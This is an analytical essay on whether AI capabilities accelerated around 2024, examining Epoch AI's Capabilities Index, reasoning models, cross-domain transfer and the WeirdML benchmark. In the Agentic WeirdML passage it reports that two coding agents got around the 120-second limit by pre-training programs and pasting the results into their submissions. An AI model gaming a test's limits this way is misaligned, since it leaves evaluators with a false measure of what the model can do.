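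$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s_{\text{reasoning}})}{c_{\text{base}}}$$

On GPQA, o1 scored as high as the curve predicts for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's pre-training compute. The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%. For Claude, Epoch AI assumed that 3.7 Sonnet was 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and found gains of between 1 and 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

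The gain differs by benchmark. With a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on OTIS Mock AIME as on GPQA. Even within mathematics, the benchmark with the larger gain varies by developer. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

Epoch AI divided Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with thinking on by its gain with thinking off to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. The two effects were roughly equal. Because the gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means each contributes a factor of about 3.2.

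That split is rough. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet, so the share assigned to training includes some of the effect of longer answers. Turning thinking on increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20, and a different token budget would have given a different split.

Reasoning training and extra computation also depend on each other, because extra computation does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. DeepSeek tested GPT-4o and R1 on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used more tokens in total than R1 did but barely changed GPT-4o's score. GPT-4o can't return to an earlier step and correct it, so repeated attempts often repeat the same mistakes.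 Much of the value of longer thinking therefore comes from the training, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

Newer models score higher partly because their developers found better pre-training methods, but the fitted curve attributes all of the improvement to compute. This overstates the effect of compute, and Epoch AI warns that the estimate may be too low as a result.

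Epoch AI also compared pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark in its collection that had scores for them, including benchmarks outside science and mathematics. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of fiction writing.

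Reasoning models did clearly better on VPCT, which also uses pictures, so images alone don't explain the weak result on GeoBench. Creative tasks can show a gain too. On AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers, o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. Epoch AI thinks easily checked answers and text-only tasks favour reasoning, but finds it hard to predict the gain on any particular benchmark. The 10% figure may be too low for real work, since most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers.

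### Earlier evidence from prompting

Some of this unevenness was visible before o1. Sprague and colleagues collected published comparisons of step-by-step prompting and ran their own tests in 2024 on 14 ordinary language models and 20 datasets. The largest gains in their tests were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. Step-by-step prompting made almost no difference on tests of common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

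The researchers base their explanation on symbolic problems, which have a natural and widely accepted formal system, such as arithmetic or first-order logic. Solving one means making a plan, for instance by turning a word problem into equations, and then carrying it out. They found that writing out the steps helped mainly with carrying out the plan, and that an ordinary program that solved the equations did better still. By their account, writing out steps helps less with questions about everyday common sense because these involve no such calculation.

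Reasoning training still helps mathematics most, but it appears to help more subjects than prompting did. R1 beat V3 in every subject area of MMLU-Pro, whereas prompting had helped only with the benchmark's mathematical questions. R1's other fine-tuning may account for some of the difference.

### Does training on mathematics and code transfer?

DeepSeek trained R1 on several subjects at once, so its scores can't show whether practice in mathematics improves anything else. Researchers can test this by training a model on mathematics alone. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of the ones strong in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred their gains better than those trained by supervised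 fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

They then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in both ways. For imitation, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct final answers. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded only correct answers. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
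|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 51.0% | 45.3% |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense, false claims | 45.7% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

(The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

Reinforcement learning raised scores in all three groups, while imitation cut scores in the last group by more than half. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word choices and internal activity less than imitation did, which may be why the model lost less of its earlier ability.

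Two tests account for much of the apparent transfer. On ACPBench, a planning test, the base model scored 10.7% and the reinforcement-trained model 65.4%. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Base models often fail to give answers in the expected form, so the low starting scores may partly reflect formatting. Imitation training raised the ACPBench score to 68.6%, which fits that explanation. Without these two tests, there is still transfer, but much less than the full averages suggest. Reinforcement learning added 9.5 points in other reasoning and 4.0 in the last group, compared with 26.2 in mathematics.

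Studies disagree on whether training on mathematics improves coding. Huan and colleagues' model improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on LiveCodeBench. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), two smaller Qwen models trained on mathematics held steady or improved slightly on a programming test and a general reasoning test. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.

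Training on code has mixed effects too. In the same study, it raised most other test scores for a model that could already follow instructions, but a base model picked up the rigid format of code, which made its answers to other questions harder to extract. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) studies how models choose the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics made them better at choosing programs, but they improved little at choosing mathematics answers after training on code. The researchers attribute the smaller gains from code partly to its noisier rewards, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a correct one can fail over a formatting detail.

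The base model's existing knowledge also seems to matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance in mathematics, coding and science, which are all common in pre-training data, improved even when the reinforcement learning used other subjects. Performance in subjects that are rarer in that data improved little unless the training included them. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, an index could show gains in several subjects after training in only one, but those subjects would tend to be ones that AI developers already emphasise.

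In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers gave two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, the same reinforcement training in mathematics. Both improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding code to Qwen3's training improved its coding but did not bring gains on all tasks. A jump in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about how a model's performance changed in other subjects, so an index has to test those subjects directly.

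## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI covers many subjects, so gains in mathematics alone are less likely to explain its 2024 acceleration than they are to explain a jump on AIME. How much less likely depends on what the index contains.

### Contents by subject

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, which the index uses to score 264 models. The collection has grown quickly. Ho and colleagues fitted 38 benchmarks in 2025, and Epoch AI's overview gives 41. The table sorts the 2025 and 2026 lists by main subject. (The 2025 list has 39 entries, one more than the paper reports fitting.)

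| Subject | 2025 list | 2026 list | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 8 | FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K |
| Coding, machine learning and security | 7 | 13 | SWE-bench Verified, WeirdML, Cybench |
| Science and factual knowledge | 6 | 8 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU, SimpleQA Verified |
| Language, common sense and writing | 10 | 11 | HellaSwag, SimpleBench, Lech Mazur Writing |
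| Puzzles and games | 4 | 7 | ARC-AGI, Chess Puzzles |
| Mainly images or video | 3 | 2 | GeoBench, VPCT |
| Computer use and office work | 4 | 7 | OSWorld, GDPval |
| Mixed or unclear | 1 | 3 | DTBench, LMCA |
| **Total** | **39** | **59** | |

The grouping is not Epoch AI's own, and some tests could fit in other groups. CadEval, for example, counts as coding because models write code that describes a three-dimensional object. Four of the eight mathematics entries are the old and new versions of two FrontierMath tests. If a model has taken both versions of a test, only the newer score counts, so no model has more than six mathematics scores.

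Mathematics and coding make up 28% of the benchmarks on the 2025 list and 36% on the 2026 list, while language and knowledge fall from 41% to 32%. By number of benchmarks, the ECI still mostly covers subjects other than mathematics and coding.

The count overstates the influence of language and knowledge on the scores of recent models. Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks rely on scores that AI developers reported, and most of these are older tests, such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, that the best models have nearly solved. Eleven of the fourteen test language, common sense or knowledge. Mathematics and coding make up 42% of the remaining 45 benchmarks, and language and knowledge make up 18%.

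Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product. Epoch AI's staff choose the benchmarks, looking for diversity, economic value, room for improvement and wide use. They also require that any benchmark Epoch AI runs itself be easy to run, and that every benchmark produce a score between 0 and 1. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the score requirement excludes WebDev Arena, which ranks models by comparing them with each other. The requirement makes sense for this kind of statistical model, but it favours tasks with a fixed standard of success over tasks judged by people's preferences.

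Two rules for preparing the scores also affect the apparent jump. For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across all settings, including the amount of thinking, so a reasoning model with adjustable effort gets its best score however much computation that took. Epoch AI also rescales scores to allow for guessing and for faulty questions. It puts the error rate of the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers at 43%, so a model that answers 40% of those questions correctly scores 40/57, or 70%.

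### The break in April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the ECI had started to rise faster. The data covered 149 models released over four years, from December 2021 onwards. To include enough older models, the analysts accepted some with only three benchmark scores. They then kept the models that had set a new record on release, which left 17 points, and fitted two connected straight lines:

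$$\text{ECI}(t) = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma \max(0,\, t - \tau)$$

The slope is β before the break at time τ and β + γ after it. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast.

Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and refitting the lines. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the date of the break. Two lines also scored better than one on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises poor fit and extra parameters, with 43.6 against 48.8 (lower is better). They scored better in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve, so a gradual acceleration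 remains possible.

Ho and colleagues had used a similar method and also found a break in April 2024, when progress sped up by a factor of 1.95. In tests on simulated data in which progress never accelerated, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected break as a reason to look for other evidence.

The break came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and even the late end of the interval falls 24 days before the release. Taken at face value, these dates mean the acceleration began with non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o, and reasoning models, the usual explanation for it, can at most have continued it.

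### A jump that the lines cannot show

The last term of the equation is zero at the break, so the two lines have to meet there and the fit cannot show a level shift. If the frontier jumps, the fitted line has to start climbing beforehand to reach the higher level.

Suppose that the frontier jumps by J points on some date and that its slope also rises from s₁ to s₂. Extended backwards, the later line crosses the earlier one this long before the jump:

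$$\text{lead time} = \frac{J}{s_2 - s_1}$$

With a jump of 5 points and a slope that rises from 8 to 15 points per year, the lines cross 5/7 of a year, or almost nine months, before the jump. The fitted break usually falls between the crossing and the jump, because the fitted line also has to stay close to the models released in between.

Epoch AI published the values behind its analysis, so the same 17 points can be fitted in other ways. The first two rows below reproduce Epoch AI's fits. The other two fits allow a jump on the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The last column extends each fit to 9 June 2026.

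| Description | Slope before | Jump | Slope after | AIC | Forecast for June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 10.9 | none | 10.9 | 48.8 | 156.9 |
| Two lines that meet in April 2024 | 8.3 | none | 15.5 | 43.6 | 162.9 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.8 | 44.2 | 156.0 |
| Jump in September 2024, new slope | 8.3 | 4.7 | 13.5 | 43.0 | 161.1 |

The last three rows have nearly the same AIC, and differences of less than about 2 mean little. (The fits with a jump fix its date at the release instead of estimating it. Counting the date as a parameter would add 2 to each of their AICs.) The data available in December 2025 were therefore compatible with an acceleration in April, a one-off jump in September, or a jump followed by faster growth. The April date is not good evidence that the acceleration came before reasoning models.

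Later models help distinguish between these possibilities. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data. The fit with a jump and no change in slope would have predicted a frontier about 6 points lower, while both fits with a steeper slope come within 1.5 points. So the index did not just jump once and then return to its old pace. The test is imperfect because Epoch AI had added benchmarks in the meantime and refitted the whole index.

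One data point also made the break look slightly too early. The December analysis lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.3. The later data has separate entries for the May version, at 127.2, and the September version, at 132.7, so the December analysis seems to have used the September model's score for the May model. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June with a score of 130, replaces that entry among the records, the best break for two connected lines moves to mid-May. This accounts for about five weeks of the five-month gap.

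### Separate lines for reasoning models

In September 2026, Epoch AI instead fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. The line for the 13 reasoning models that set records among reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, rises by 14 points a year. The line for the 10 record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises by 6 points a year.

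These lines don't have to meet, so they can show a jump.

| Date | Reasoning line | Non-reasoning line | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 137.3 | 132.6 | 4.7 |
| 27 February 2025 | 143.8 | 135.5 | 8.3 |

The gap on the first date is about nine months of progress at the slower rate, and is somewhat smaller than the ECI gaps within the DeepSeek and Qwen3 pairs. The two lines cross in early February 2024 if extended backwards, so a connected fit would tend to put its break well before o1-preview, even if nothing unusual had happened before September.

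The gap then grew by 3.6 points in five and a half months, which suggests a slope change on top of the level shift. But the non-reasoning line's slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on its first point, because it averages one nearly flat year and one fast one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year later with a score only 0.3 points higher. Over the following twelve months, the non-reasoning record rose by 11.1 points.

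The table compares the two versions of the non-reasoning line.

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning slope, points a year | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning slope, points a year | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Gap on 12 September 2024 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Gap on 27 February 2025 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The gap in September 2024 barely changes, but the difference between the slopes falls by more than half. The case for an initial jump of about 5 points is therefore stronger than the case that reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as the others.

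Neither version of the slower line is clearly right. Leaving GPT-4 out starts the line at the end of a flat stretch, which exaggerates the later growth. Including it makes the line depend heavily on one very uncertain score, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version. If the March score is too high, progress in 2023 was faster than it looks and the acceleration in 2024 was smaller.

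The non-reasoning models' fast year also suggests that some of the acceleration behind the April break may have started before o1-preview, for reasons unrelated to long chains of reasoning. Or developers may already have been training models that answered directly, using methods similar to those used for reasoning models. The ECI contains only scores, so it can't distinguish these explanations.

The comparison also ends with GPT-4.5, so nobody knows whether ordinary models would have continued at 6 points a year, at 11, or at some other rate. In Epoch AI's data, the reasoning line has not flattened. Extended to 26 November 2026, it reaches 168.6, with a 90% prediction interval of 165.0 to 174.7. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 lies near the top of that range, though it comes from the newer Bayesian version of the index and may not be exactly comparable.

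### Benchmarks that follow the models

Even a lasting acceleration in the ECI could come partly from changes in the tests, an objection Gregory Lewis develops in *General capability*. Benchmark builders want tests that separate current models, so they look for tasks that those models are beginning to solve. Lewis notes that reasoning models arrived together with a wave of new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If these benchmarks suit reasoning models, the mix of tests shifts in those models' favour, and the index rises faster even if their other abilities improve at the usual pace.

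The release dates that Ho and colleagues give support part of this account. Of the 39 benchmarks on their list, 17 appeared after o1-preview, when their makers could already see what reasoning models did well. Mathematics and coding make up 2 of the 17 benchmarks released before 2024 (12%) and 9 of the 22 released from 2024 onwards (41%). Some of the newer benchmarks in other subjects also need many steps of reasoning, so counting by subject isn't enough to show how well the newer benchmarks suit reasoning models.

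Lewis also looks for signs of the change in the index's own estimates. On average, the slopes of benchmarks from 2024 onwards are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large parameter values. One would expect steeper slopes if the newer tests matched the skills in which the models differ.

Steep slopes alone don't create an acceleration, because a correct estimate of the slope cancels their effect. If a test's slope is 1.5 times as steep, the same change in log-odds translates into only two-thirds as many index points. But under the least-squares method that the ECI used at the time, such a test also has 2.25 times the weight at the same score. If the steeper tests also focus more on the skills that reasoning training improves, those skills will affect the index more than the number of benchmarks suggests.

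In the notes to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. New benchmarks might be better at separating models, in which case the index would correct for this and show real progress. Older tests might also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them. Lewis did not refit the ECI separately on older and newer benchmarks because, with such sparse data, noise alone might make the acceleration disappear.

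Epoch AI's replies address only part of the objection. On breadth, it says that it looks for diverse benchmarks and that a wider range of difficulties makes the estimates more precise. It adds that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. That should limit how much a model gains from excelling at a single type of test, but less so when many of the informative tests measure the same skills, as section 2's calculation of effective weights showed.

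Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and counters it by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. These two sources cover 45 of the 59 benchmarks on the 2026 list. The other 14 matter most for older models, so selective reporting there would tend to raise the early part of the trend and make the later acceleration look smaller. Selective reporting is therefore unlikely to have caused the 2024 rise.

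Independent testing prevents a developer from hiding a bad score on an existing benchmark, but it doesn't affect which benchmarks people build, so it doesn't answer Lewis's point. Epoch AI also concedes that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. That would not explain the trends described here, because every record-setting model in both analyses was closed.

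### Tests of the choice of benchmarks

Ho and colleagues say that their results are sensitive to which benchmarks they include. They tested this by removing benchmarks at random, which changed the average rate of progress by no more than about a fifth. They also compared benchmarks that developers care about with benchmarks that developers seem to ignore.

For this comparison, the researchers called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They compared 9 optimized-for benchmarks with the 10 others that had the most scores, using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards to keep the groups similar in difficulty. They estimated every model's capability separately from each group, adding the same anchor benchmark to both groups to put the estimates on one scale. They then repeated the process with different anchors.

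Models scored 0.12 units higher in capability on the optimised-for benchmarks, which the researchers equate to two months of progress. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they divided the benchmarks into random groups. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so random divisions often produced differences at least as large. The test gave no clear evidence that developers had inflated their results by training for the benchmarks they report.

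The comparison also provides a little evidence about subjects, although the researchers did not design it for that. Six of the nine optimised-for benchmarks test mathematics, coding or security, while most of the recent benchmarks that developers had not reported test other things, such as games, writing, images and office work. If models had a very large advantage in mathematics and coding, the difference between the groups should have been larger. But if Lewis's objection is right, the difference should grow when reasoning models arrive, and the result could hide that change because it averages over models from before and after that date.

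A more direct test would remove the mathematics and coding benchmarks, refit the index and check whether the break and the jump remain. Neither Ho and colleagues nor Lewis reports doing this. In a discussion of its launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI said it planned to let users choose their own benchmark subsets, which would make the test easy to run. The separate mathematics and software indices can't replace this test, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* instead compared the ECI with three other measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four.

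## Four measures compared: three accelerate and one does not

The ECI's acceleration could come from its benchmarks or its statistical method. In April 2026, Epoch AI checked this by looking for the same acceleration in three other measures. One was the 50% time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. Epoch AI built the other two, one from mathematics problems and one from WeirdML. Only the WeirdML measure showed no acceleration.

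The measures overlap. The ECI includes WeirdML, as well as FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also used in the mathematics measure. Agreement between the ECI and the mathematics measure is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

### A mathematics index built from single questions

The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME, the hardest level of MATH, and results from MathArena, a site that tests models on mathematics competitions. The ECI gives each benchmark a single difficulty. For mathematics, Epoch AI had the result of every question, so it fitted the ECI's logistic formula to individual questions. The formula then gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly, and each question has its own difficulty and slope a. To fix the scale, Epoch AI took the questions that the most models had answered, picked the one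 of median difficulty, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model one unit above that question has a 73% chance of solving it, and an 88% chance of solving a question of the same difficulty with a slope of 2.

The fit minimises binary cross-entropy, in which the loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave it. If the formula gives a 90% chance of success, the loss is 0.11 for a correct answer and 2.30 for a wrong one. Penalties on the parameters stop an unusual question from getting an enormous slope, and Epoch AI set them so that 95% of the slopes lie within a factor of 10 of the median. Epoch AI then rescaled the abilities using the ECI's two anchor models.

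Cross-entropy also changes how quickly easy questions lose influence. With difficulties and slopes held fixed, the best estimate of a model's ability satisfies

$$\sum_j a_j (y_j - p_j) = 0$$

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the predicted chance of success. Repeating the earlier derivation of effective weights from this condition gives each question a weight proportional to a²p(1 − p). Easy questions therefore lose influence more slowly than under the least-squares method that the ECI used at the time, as they do in its later Bayesian version. The weights also add up over questions, so a long test counts for more than a short one of similar difficulty and slope.

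The mathematics index can't show whether other subjects accelerated. Its advantage is that the mix of subjects can't drift, because there is only one.

The WeirdML index works in a similar way, but its data are accuracies instead of right and wrong answers. Epoch AI first rescaled each accuracy to allow for guessing and for tasks on which a perfect score is impossible:

$$p = \max\left(0, \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{guessing rate}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{guessing rate}}\right)$$

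For instance, an accuracy of 65% becomes 0.5 on a task with a guessing rate of 50% and a ceiling of 80%. The analysts then fitted the same curve by least squares.

### Eight curves and a forecasting test

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
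| Reasoning split | One line for each kind of model | A level shift, a slope change or both |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with a single bend | A change of pace on some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage a year |
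| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at t₀ |

For time horizons, the analysts fitted the curves to the logarithm, so a single line already means exponential growth.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, compared the forecast with later scores, added the next observation and repeated the process. The measure of error was the root mean square:

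$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\text{forecast}_k - \text{actual}_k)^2}$$

A curve that misses three releases by 1, 2 and 3 points has an error of 2.2. The analysts calculated this error for the next observation alone and for windows of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They decided in advance to use the six-month window as the main one, because it is long enough for a real forecast but short enough for the limited data. The forecasts began in January 2024 for METR's time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

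A burst of small releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI repeated the test on four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a record on release, and another contained the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were daily series of the best score so far, one rising in steps and the other climbing gradually between records. The main conclusions held in all four.

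The reasoning split has an advantage in this comparison because it uses information from outside the scores, namely which models count as reasoning models, and because Epoch AI already knew from its earlier analysis that the ECI's trend had changed slope in 2024. It also has a disadvantage, because the slope for reasoning models can't be estimated until at least two of them have appeared.

### A jump and a steeper line

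The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

The evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for this shape. Epoch AI reran the comparison many times, leaving out one release or a tenth of the daily data each time, and kept every curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of the reruns. On each measure alone, several other accelerating curves also did well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate. The shape also matters for the size of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had estimated the speed-up at 90% for the ECI and only 40% for time horizons.

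The split also doesn't isolate the effect of long reasoning. Within a few months, developers began to use more computation at answer time, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning and released models that write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes, though Epoch AI acknowledges that they don't coincide exactly.

### What WeirdML asks of a model

*WeirdML* has 17 machine-learning tasks on unusual data. In one, each example is a set of 512 points in a plane. Some points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model being tested has to write a program that learns from 1,000 labelled examples to name the shape in new ones. Other tasks include reassembling shuffled pieces of an image, predicting the results of beginners' chess games from the moves, and recognising digits with only 26 labelled examples. Six tasks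 have public descriptions. The details of the rest are hidden, which makes it harder for developers to train for those tasks.

The model gets a task description and some sample code, but it can't explore the data or test its program before submitting it. The program runs on one graphics card with 12 GB of memory and must finish within 120 seconds. The model then sees the program's output and its accuracy on the test data, and can submit a revised version. It gets five submissions, and the best one counts. For most models, the author repeats the whole procedure five times per task and averages the results.

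WeirdML did not accelerate with the other measures, even though it tests programming and a computer grades it automatically, so neither feature seems to be enough to produce an acceleration. Gains can also differ within "coding", as in the DeepSeek pair, where the gain was much larger on programming contests than on software repair.

### Whether the restrictions explain the result

Epoch AI offers two explanations. One is that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on settings as restricted as WeirdML's, which allows five attempts and no external tools. This is hard to check directly because developers rarely publish their training tasks in detail, but it is plausible. Grading one WeirdML attempt can take two minutes on a graphics card, and slow tests led DeepSeek to do little reinforcement learning on software engineering.

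*Agentic WeirdML* (2026), a later experiment by the benchmark's author, shows how much the restrictions matter. It gave the same 17 tasks to two recent models working as coding agents. Each agent could explore the training data, run experiments on a graphics card and use up to 20 million tokens per task, but still had only five scored submissions and no internet access.

| Model | Standard test | As an agent | Share of remaining gap closed |
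|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 87.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 88.3% | 46% |

The last column measures progress towards 92.3%, the average across tasks of the best score any model had reached. The agents set few new records on individual tasks and gained mostly by coming close to the best known score more consistently.

The agents also found a way around the 120-second time limit. In one of its two runs, each agent trained programs in advance and pasted the results into its submissions as text, so no training was needed within the limit. Claude Opus 4.7 did this on five tasks and GPT-5.5 on four. Only one of these submissions beat the best known score. The author wasn't sure whether they affected the results much and let them stand.

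The restrictions clearly lower scores, but if they reduced every model's measured ability by the same amount, the trend line would sit lower with the same slope. They would remove an acceleration only if they reduced the measured ability of newer models more than that of older ones. The two agents are both from 2026, and the one that scored higher on the standard test lost less under the restrictions. Giving the same tools to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 would be a better test of Epoch AI's explanation.

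### Whether there are too few early models

Epoch AI's other explanation is a lack of data. WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models arrived, because models released before mid-2023 generally couldn't take in enough text to attempt the tasks.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026), a separate analysis by the benchmark's author, converts scores into human working time. No people had done the tasks under timed conditions, so four AI models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores. A single exponential curve fitted the record-setting models well, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). The author's own estimates for three tasks were three to eight times lower than the AI models' estimates. Adjusting for them lengthened the doubling time only to 5.7 months, so the estimated pace is more reliable than the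 estimated working times. The author saw no bend in the trend in spring 2024 but considered this weak evidence because only a couple of models came before then.

The ECI is a useful comparison because it covers the same ten models. The table combines the time horizons from *WeirdML Time Horizons* with ECI values from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model | Release | WeirdML time horizon (95% interval) | ECI |
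|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 min (4–51 min) | 121.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 h (16 min–2.3 h) | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 h (59 min–3.5 h) | 130.0 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 h (4.2–10.5 h) | 135.8 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 8.4 h (5.8–13.6 h) | 146.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 11.8 h (7.2–18.9 h) | 147.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 h (8.6–24.1 h) | 150.0 |
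| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22.3 h (14.4–36.2 h) | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 h (18.3–54.4 h) | 153.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 h (21.6–62.4 h) | 155.0 |

With WeirdML time horizons on a logarithmic scale, fitting one line to the first three models and another to the seven reasoning models gives this result.

| | WeirdML | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pace | 2.2 doublings a year | 7.6 points a year |
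| Later pace | 1.9 doublings a year | 13.5 points a year |
| Later pace divided by earlier pace | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Gap between the lines on 12 September 2024 | 0.9 doublings | 5.7 points |

With identical models and dates, the ECI accelerates and WeirdML does not, which seems to count against the missing-data explanation. However, much of this contrast comes from o1-preview, which did unusually well on WeirdML. Its time horizon there was 6.2 hours, compared with the 3.4 hours given by a single line through all ten models. Without o1-preview, the later pace is 2.6 doublings a year on WeirdML (1.2 times the earlier pace) and 10.9 points a year on the ECI (1.4 times).

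The earlier pace is also very uncertain. Moving GPT-4 alone from the bottom of its interval to the top changes that pace from 4.9 doublings a year to 1.0. Progress on WeirdML slowed by more than half when reasoning models arrived if the earlier pace was 4.9, but almost doubled in speed if it was 1.0. Epoch AI is therefore right that the test has little power to detect a break.

The gap in September 2024 suggests that WeirdML may also have had a jump. The gap equals about five months of progress at the earlier pace, compared with nine months on the ECI. If the jump is real, reasoning models raised WeirdML scores in one step without clearly changing the rate of progress. Epoch AI's forecasting test could easily miss this, because it began in January 2025 and scored curves on how well they predicted later results.

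### Lewis's reading of WeirdML

WeirdML is also relevant to Lewis's objection that new benchmarks tilted the ECI towards the strengths of reasoning models. In *General capability*, Lewis treats WeirdML as a rough negative control, a case where the suspected cause is absent, so the effect should be too. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its trend line doesn't pass from older tests to newer ones with steeper slopes. If that transition caused the acceleration in the other measures, WeirdML should show no acceleration.

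Lewis finds a weaker version of the same pattern in the mathematics index. The hardest level of MATH is the index's only main component from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than the later tests' slopes. The bend in the mathematics index also looks smaller to Lewis than the bend in the ECI, as one would expect if a smaller change in the tests caused a smaller acceleration. Lewis admits that this may be wishful thinking.

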